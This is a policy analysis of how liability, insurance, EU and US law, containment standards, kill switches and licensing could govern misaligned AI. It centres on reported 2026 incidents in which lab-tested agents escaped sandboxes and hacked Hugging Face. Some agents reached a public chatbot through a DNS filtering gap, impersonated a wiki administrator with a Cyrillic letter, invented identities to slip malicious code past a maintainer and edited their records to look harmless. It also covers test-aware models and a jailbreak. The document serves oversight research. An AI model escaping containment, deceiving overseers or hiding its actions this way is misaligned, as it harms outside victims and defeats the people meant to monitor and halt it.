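When a misaligned system causes harm, no criminal intervenes between the developer and the victim, so the developer might blame the system instead. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The chatbot's error was an ordinary accident, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a system with an unintended goal.

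California has put the same principle into statute. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that they could not have foreseen the harm. The developer of a misaligned system would probably try that defence, but it can hardly claim that the general danger was unforeseeable, because researchers have warned for years that models may pursue unintended goals.

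The Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Once a model is on sale, a maker who argues that it acted on its own therefore comes close to admitting that it was defective.

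Liability is less clear when a model escapes during a test, because a maker has a defence if it never put the product on the market. Soares reports Gori's concern that a manufacturer can argue it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

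In *Veedfald* (2001), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice said that the defence mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer took the product out of the manufacturing process, for example by stealing it. If an AI model breaks out by itself, no other person has taken it, so a court could reasonably refuse the defence to a developer that chose to run the model on a weakly secured network. But the developer could argue that it had not finished making the product. Until a court decides, the directive's protection is weakest while a model is still being developed, which is also when developers know least about it.

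The directive also allows claims only from individuals, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, or damage to property and data that they do not use solely for professional purposes. If an escaped model damaged a company's servers, the company would have to rely on an EU country's ordinary negligence law, under which it would usually have to prove fault.

### Charging for a disaster that nobody could pay for

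In Shavell's model, a firm that faces only liability ignores the part of any harm that exceeds the value of its assets. The law professor Gabriel Weil concludes in Noema that ordinary damages are ineffective at controlling AI risks too large to insure.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for part of this risk in advance. Courts would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

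Suppose a weakness in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million, but no company could pay for it if it happened. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer expects to pay an extra 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. This gives the developer a reason to spend money on fixing the weakness.

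The award depends heavily on the estimated probability of disaster. If the chance were one in 10,000 instead, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least that much, and a jury would have to decide which probability to use.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. The awards in the example are 20 and 2,000 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, makes a similar objection. It adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that occasional punitive awards would be an unreliable guide to what companies should fix.

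A developer might also prevent the near misses and leave the larger danger alone, which would reduce the damages it pays but deprive everyone else of warnings. Weil accepted this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He argues that punitive damages should be high only where the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. This principle is right, but applying it requires an understanding of AI failures that courts don't have and researchers are still developing.

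In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that liability does not work well if a catastrophe comes without warning shots. This would be a serious gap for a misaligned system that behaved well until it could do great damage. Weil adds that liability is a poor tool against racing between companies. If one company's progress leads its rivals to take less care, a court can't fairly hold that company liable for what its rivals do.

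Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy. For a talk at Harvard College (2026), he announced a framework that combines punitive damages, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability already applies to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* against three other scholars who think that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues mainly that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The three scholars have the stronger case on catastrophes, because liability can make a developer take more care, but only a rule set in advance can stop a test that nobody should run.

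### When insurers regulate well

Compulsory insurance would turn a remote chance of a huge bill into a regular payment. It could also make companies less careful, because their insurers would bear the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a professional interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

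Insurers can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, pay for safety research and refuse cover. The best precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the inspections. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that such efforts work better for large, rare accidents. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic risks such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but it sometimes increased smaller, more frequent kinds of pollution.

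Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer, by helping customers avoid blame. This is easier under negligence law, where a company usually escapes liability by following normal industry practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry may then prefer that standards stay low. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the insurer pays whether or not its customer was careless.

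Insurance covers misuse poorly. No one can insure a crime they intend to commit, and Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police". A developer could insure itself against having carelessly helped a criminal, but attackers change their methods, which makes the losses hard to predict. Insurance suits misalignment better, since the developer does not intend the harm. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic non-product accident is a model under test that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

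Such cover barely exists. Ordinary policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured amount for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million. Above about $500 million, he expects insurers to offer no cover unless governments intervene.

Trout therefore recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, only against named catastrophes, and for at least $2 billion. A developer could not use its own insurer, but governments would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. If the developers refused, governments would threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making developers strictly liable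 for such events but capping what they owe, as with nuclear power. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above it unless the government paid.

He had expected insurance to help mainly by covering bills that AI companies could not pay, but he now thinks overconfidence and the race for customers distort the companies' decisions more than the prospect of such bills does. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

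If he is right, higher premiums may not change their behaviour much either. The insurer's most effective power would be to refuse cover, because under a mandate a developer could not legally operate without insurance. That would make the insurer a private licensing authority. Unlike officials, its staff would have money at stake, but they would have just as little evidence. Trout found that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about, but have made ruinous mistakes about those they had not, such as large terrorist attacks before 2001.

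### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks no compensation for Hugging Face and relies on two broad state laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares, and he argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer.

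Both claims are based on OpenAI's decisions, so the state need not prove what goal the agents were pursuing. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

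The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. California's courts accepted a similar theory in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), which made former sellers of lead paint pay to remove it from homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to a drug company's sales of opioids. OpenAI can argue that a test lasting a few days is unlike paint that stays on the walls for decades, and Bonta will probably reply that the testing continues.

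The fines may be small, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from both OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, and a million such people would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. An order to change its testing would probably matter most, because it could prevent another incident. A judge would then be setting safety standards for a frontier developer, which is normally a regulator's job.

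The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet tested either theory against an AI developer's internal experiments. It already shows how hard it can be to gather evidence for liability. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A private victim who can't issue subpoenas before suing would know even less.

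Four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the developers under the same competition law. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under that law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

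## What changes when the system pursues a goal nobody gave it?

California's case concerns harm that began inside OpenAI, while the company was testing its own agents. Most AI rules apply later, when a company releases a model or a customer starts using it. Misalignment also makes good test results weaker evidence of safety and means that penalties can influence only the developer.

### Harm before release

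Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, calls the use of unreleased models inside AI companies an enormous blind spot in policy. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. By July 2026 the White House was in effect requiring developers of the most advanced models to run safety tests before a wide release. Toner objects that this requirement ignores everything a company does with a model before then. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, takes the same position for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York.

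Suppose a company trains a model for four months, uses it internally for two and then releases it. A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover those six months. If the company built the model only for research and never releases it, the rule never applies.

Those months can also be riskier than the ones after release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Developers also weaken safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do. OpenAI did this in the July test, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Research can also involve far more agents than an ordinary customer would use. OpenAI had 10,000 work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

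### What tests and penalties can still do

A good test result proves less about an AI model than about a car's brakes, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "eval-awareness".

Suppose one model in five is misaligned, and a test catches 90% of those and never fails a sound model. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being misaligned. But if half of the misaligned models behave well whenever someone tests them, the test catches only 45%, and the chance rises to 12%. Nobody knows what share of misaligned models would behave this way, so a regulator can't correct for it. Tests are still worth running because a failure still shows that a model is misaligned, but a pass should not be enough to justify removing other protections.

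Fines can't prevent a system from pursuing a goal nobody gave it, because the developer who pays them may not know what goal the system has learned. But the developer does decide which networks the system can reach, who monitors it and how quickly they can stop it. Most proposed rules for misalignment apply to these decisions.

### Duties during training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a long-term aim for AI because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is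 hard to predict.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September showed that a safety case can rest on a false assumption. One of the company's agents was working on a search task during training and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

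The first assumption was false and the second was true, since the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. Writing the assumptions down made it easy to see which had failed, but nobody had found the gap before the agent did. A legal duty to write safety cases would therefore do little unless it also required people outside the project to try to disprove the main assumptions before training starts.

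### Reports on models in internal use

Toner's most immediate proposal is for developers to run their existing pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model inside the company. This would be cheap because the tests already exist. But a model that enters internal use at a random point in the quarter would wait more than six weeks on average for its first test, and up to three months, while an incident can be over in days. Quarterly tests would show officials what companies have built, but a check before each new model enters internal use would do more to prevent harm.

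Toner also wants a duty to report incidents, and the record of voluntary disclosure supports this. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website, and the company didn't tell the authorities until September. Toner wrote in July that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. That is debatable in the EU. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act, about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. A reporting duty is not much better than voluntary disclosure if companies can ignore it without a penalty.

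For the longer term, Toner suggests borrowing the banking practice of "resident examiners", teams of regulators who work inside the largest banks. Two developers have adopted a private version. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

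These arrangements address a shortage of knowledge. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips says that governments lack the technical expertise and the awareness of what happens inside the models. An evaluator who works on site can gain both. But these evaluators are there because the companies invited them, whereas a bank can't decline its examiners. A law could keep the same people and give them a right of entry and a duty to report to a public authority.

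### Containment standards

In biomedical research, the more dangerous a microbe is, the stricter the laboratory's protections must be. Toner suggests that a similar rule could apply to AI. A weak model might then need only ordinary computer security, while one that could break into networks would have to run without an internet connection.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline. Its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three barriers that separate a model from the internet during research: a sandbox that restricts what it may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone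 to prevent harm at this stage.

If each barrier failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But the failures may be related, because a model skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next. If a shared weakness let a model through all three once in 1,000 attempts, the risk would be about 1,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. OpenAI has therefore set teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A containment standard should require attacks of this kind as well as a list of equipment.

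Containment mostly ends when internal deployment begins. OpenAI's staff then use the model for everyday work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing systems. The company calls this a major change in risk. Protection now depends more on tests of the model's alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring, so OpenAI requires a safety review before internal deployment. A legal requirement would add most here, because the developer relies more heavily on test results and the people reviewing them work for a company that wants to use the model.

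### The ability to halt a system

In the September incident, a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it arrived. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An agent taking one action a second would take about 9,000 actions in that time.

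OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that it operates on the servers that run the model, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models in research stops too.

The agent in the example would take only 35 actions after the order instead of 9,000. But if the alert and the acknowledgement took 18 minutes, as they did in September, it would have taken more than 1,000 before then. Further gains will have to come mainly from detecting trouble sooner or stopping the model before anyone confirms the alert.

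The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is based on the idea that developers should have a duty to be able to halt their systems. This duty is unusually easy to enforce, because an inspector can order a drill and time it. Its main limit is that a developer can only switch off computers it controls. If a model has copied itself elsewhere, the developer can't reach the copy, so the duty is of little use without good containment.

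### A slower pace

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. In August OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the break-in and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk.

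In September, OpenAI went further and stopped the affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the restart at 1 October, after 11 days. The company did not continue training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned a new run with alignment improvements. This was a serious response to a small incident, but OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and decided when it had been met.

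Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for wanting the whole industry to slow down. The first is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because their abilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal forecast, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that abilities are growing faster than safeguards.

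Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about deception or cheating from the weak models of the time. Today's models deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a case for what Gans calls lab learning, and the benefit depends on the quality of the research that companies do in that time.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a complete pause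 as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the September proposal. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A limit on speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, and the companies' support for slowing down has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Both problems are reasons for a public authority to set the limit rather than reasons to have no limit.

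Deciding what to limit becomes harder. On 1 December OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what would count as passing. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, and a lower number means better predictions. Officials could check this figure easily, but it is a poor guide to danger by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting as an agent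 without making it better at predicting text.

### Does EU law reach a model in testing?

The European Commission believes it already has the powers it needs. It told Soares that under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The Commission interprets that lifecycle as starting with the first large training run. When reporters asked about Amodei's proposal in September, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

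The act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires these developers to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which can happen long before release.

Other provisions point the opposite way. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before that point. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of reach of the Commission, whose AI Office enforces these rules. Gianmarco Gori, who calls the act "product legislation", is more cautious. He told Soares that there is no clear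 consensus, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

Article 2 withdraws the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That hardly describes an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real company.

The best way to reconcile these provisions is probably to read them as requiring a developer to manage risks while developing a model it means to sell. On that reading, the Commission's case is strong for a model already on sale, because the exemption no longer applies, and reasonable for one about to go on sale. It is weakest for a research model that the company never intends to release. OpenAI has described the main model in the July break-in as this kind of research model, although Toner's earlier account, based on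 the company's first announcement, also included a model that was already public.

Even if the duties apply, the remedies may not work. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model, but none of these affects a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can respond to such an order by shutting down one model and using another. He would prefer regulators to check whether companies keep their promises in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and to spell out what they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a problem is solved. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs more money, expertise and political backing to use them.

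The Commission has started to test its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

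By 6 December the Commission had only sent these requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The companies could challenge it in court, and a ruling would show whether the lifecycle reading is correct. If it is not, the EU would have to amend the act to cover models still in testing.

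### If "misalignment" is only poor engineering

Some critics think talk of misaligned or rogue systems makes ordinary carelessness sound mysterious. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. California's complaint against OpenAI also dismisses the word. On a stronger version of this view, "misalignment" is an inflated term for bad engineering, and the safety duties that apply to any hazardous business would cover the same conduct.

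Much of the evidence fits this view. A gap in a filter let OpenAI's agent reach the chatbot, and a shutdown mechanism failed. Anthropic and Meta had mistakenly given their agents internet access. A Google model guessed passwords to get into three companies' systems, which it mistook for part of its test. That case looks more like a misunderstanding than an unintended goal, so it counts as an accident.

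But poor engineering explains an agent's escape better than it explains what the agent did next. Moody's own article describes a test at AISI in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to win a maintainer's approval, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki to use as a message board and posed as its administrator by swapping one letter of the name for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Unlike a badly built bridge, an agent may search for weaknesses, so an engineer has to protect against the rarest flaw as well as the most likely one.

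The disagreement matters less for policy than it first appears, because most of the proposed rules would be worth having either way.

| Rule | If the system has an unintended goal | If the fault is only poor engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training | Needed, with outsiders attacking its assumptions | Survives as ordinary safety paperwork |
| Tests of internal models | Useful, but a pass proves little | Survive, and a pass proves more |
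| Incident reports | Needed | Survive unchanged |
| Embedded evaluators | Needed to examine training as well as finished models | Occasional inspections may be enough |
| Containment | Must withstand a skilled attacker | Survives, with a lower standard |
| Ability to halt | Needed | Survives unchanged |
| Pause after an incident | Until the developer understands the behaviour | Until the developer repairs the fault |
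| Slower pace for the whole industry | Gives alignment research time to catch up | Loses most of its justification |

Toner's comparisons support the right-hand column. Regulators supervise what happens inside chemical plants, banks and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on the hazard having goals of its own. The objection to rules triggered by release also holds, because a badly secured test can hurt outsiders whatever made the agent misbehave.

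Governments should require containment, incident reports and a tested means of halting a system now, without waiting for researchers to agree on a definition of misalignment. An industry-wide slowdown is the main exception, because it would cost far more and the case for it depends on evidence that models keep pursuing unintended goals after developers have made ordinary repairs. If better filters and working shutdown switches are enough, a regulator can order those repairs and let everyone else carry on, as aviation authorities ground only the type of aircraft that crashed.

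## Can one licence cover all three?

A licence would let a government stop the use of an AI system, just as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft because it needed official approval to fly. A licence can also carry many conditions, so lawmakers could put tests for misuse, accidents and misalignment into a single permit. The main difficulty is that officials can check only what exists on the day a company applies.

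### What a licence can attach to

Aviation authorities license the aircraft design, the factory, the airline and the pilot separately. An AI licence could likewise apply to a developer, a training run, a finished model or a particular use.

A developer's licence would resemble a bank's charter. Before a company could build frontier models, officials would check its computer security, staff, emergency plans and ability to pay damages. These checks should reduce accidents caused by carelessness and make models harder to steal. The licence would also cover internal deployment, because the company would have to hold it the whole time. But officials would learn little about any one model from the checks, and a careful company can still train a model with abilities it did not expect.

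A licence for a training run applies earliest, so it suits misalignment, which can do damage before release. Officials would have no finished model to test, but they could examine how the developer plans to contain, monitor and halt the model, and how earlier or smaller versions behaved. Refusing a licence would also postpone any misuse or accidents involving the model. But officials would sometimes refuse a model that would have been harmless.

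Requiring a licence to release a model is a good way to limit misuse. Before release, testers can measure how much the model helps with an attack and how easily people can get around its safeguards, and most attackers can't use it yet. For an open-weight model, this is the last point at which refusing a licence can work. A release licence comes too late if a misaligned model does damage inside the company, unless the developer also needs permission to deploy it internally.

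Licensing a particular use of AI works well against accidents, because officials know the task and the surroundings. California decides where Waymo's cars may drive, and Utah's pilot confines Nolla's system to acne treatments. But a criminal will not apply for a licence, and a misaligned agent may act outside the approved use. Governments can also license the people who receive a technology, as they do with export licences, which can help against misuse.

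Lawmakers could write all of these conditions into one document, but Tinbergen would still count them as several instruments, because officials could tighten the rules on training without changing the rules on release.

### What the proposals would test

The best-known academic case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They doubt that voluntary standards will be enough for models that could seriously endanger the public, and discuss licences for developing and releasing them. A developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a weapon, and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would check these assessments, and the results would determine how the developer could release the model. Assessing capabilities addresses misuse, and assessing controllability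 addresses misalignment and some accidents.

In 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The tests would look for loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to critical infrastructure and ways for foreign adversaries to turn the model into a weapon. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

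This list is broad enough to cover misuse, misalignment and some serious accidents. But the bill requires developers only to cooperate with the programme before release, so they could apparently release a model that had tested badly. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

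The minimum fine for breaking these rules would be $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars might treat that as a fee, although Biometric Update says it would hurt even the largest companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans in June 2026. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, they differ mainly in whether the government could block a release. OpenAI would make developers submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation, but the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

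Proposals in Congress range just as widely. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have private auditors examine large developers twice a year. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that no federal agency could veto a release under the draft. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats support, would go furthest. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

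| Proposal | What needs permission | What the examiners would check | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues | Release, and possibly development | Dangerous capabilities and controllability | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Weapons, loss of control, scheming, infrastructure | Only if the developer does not cooperate |
| OpenAI's plan | Nothing, but evaluation is compulsory | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, AI that improves itself | No |
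| Anthropic's plan | Release | Results of safety tests | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Nothing, but audits are compulsory | Compliance with safety duties | No |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | The developer's computers and premises | Yes |

### How the United States came close to licensing in 2026

None of these proposals had been put into practice when the US government began controlling releases by other means. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House started work on an executive order. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

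Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) observed that the order was formally voluntary but still set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

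Ten days later the government used a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version on public sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

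*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the stated reason for the controls was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, which another American company had reported to officials. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had published no evidence that would let anyone check the company's account.

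The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant the department that power, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

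Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that on 25 June officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and Axios reported that it released the model to about 20 companies the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called this the quickest route to a wider release but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

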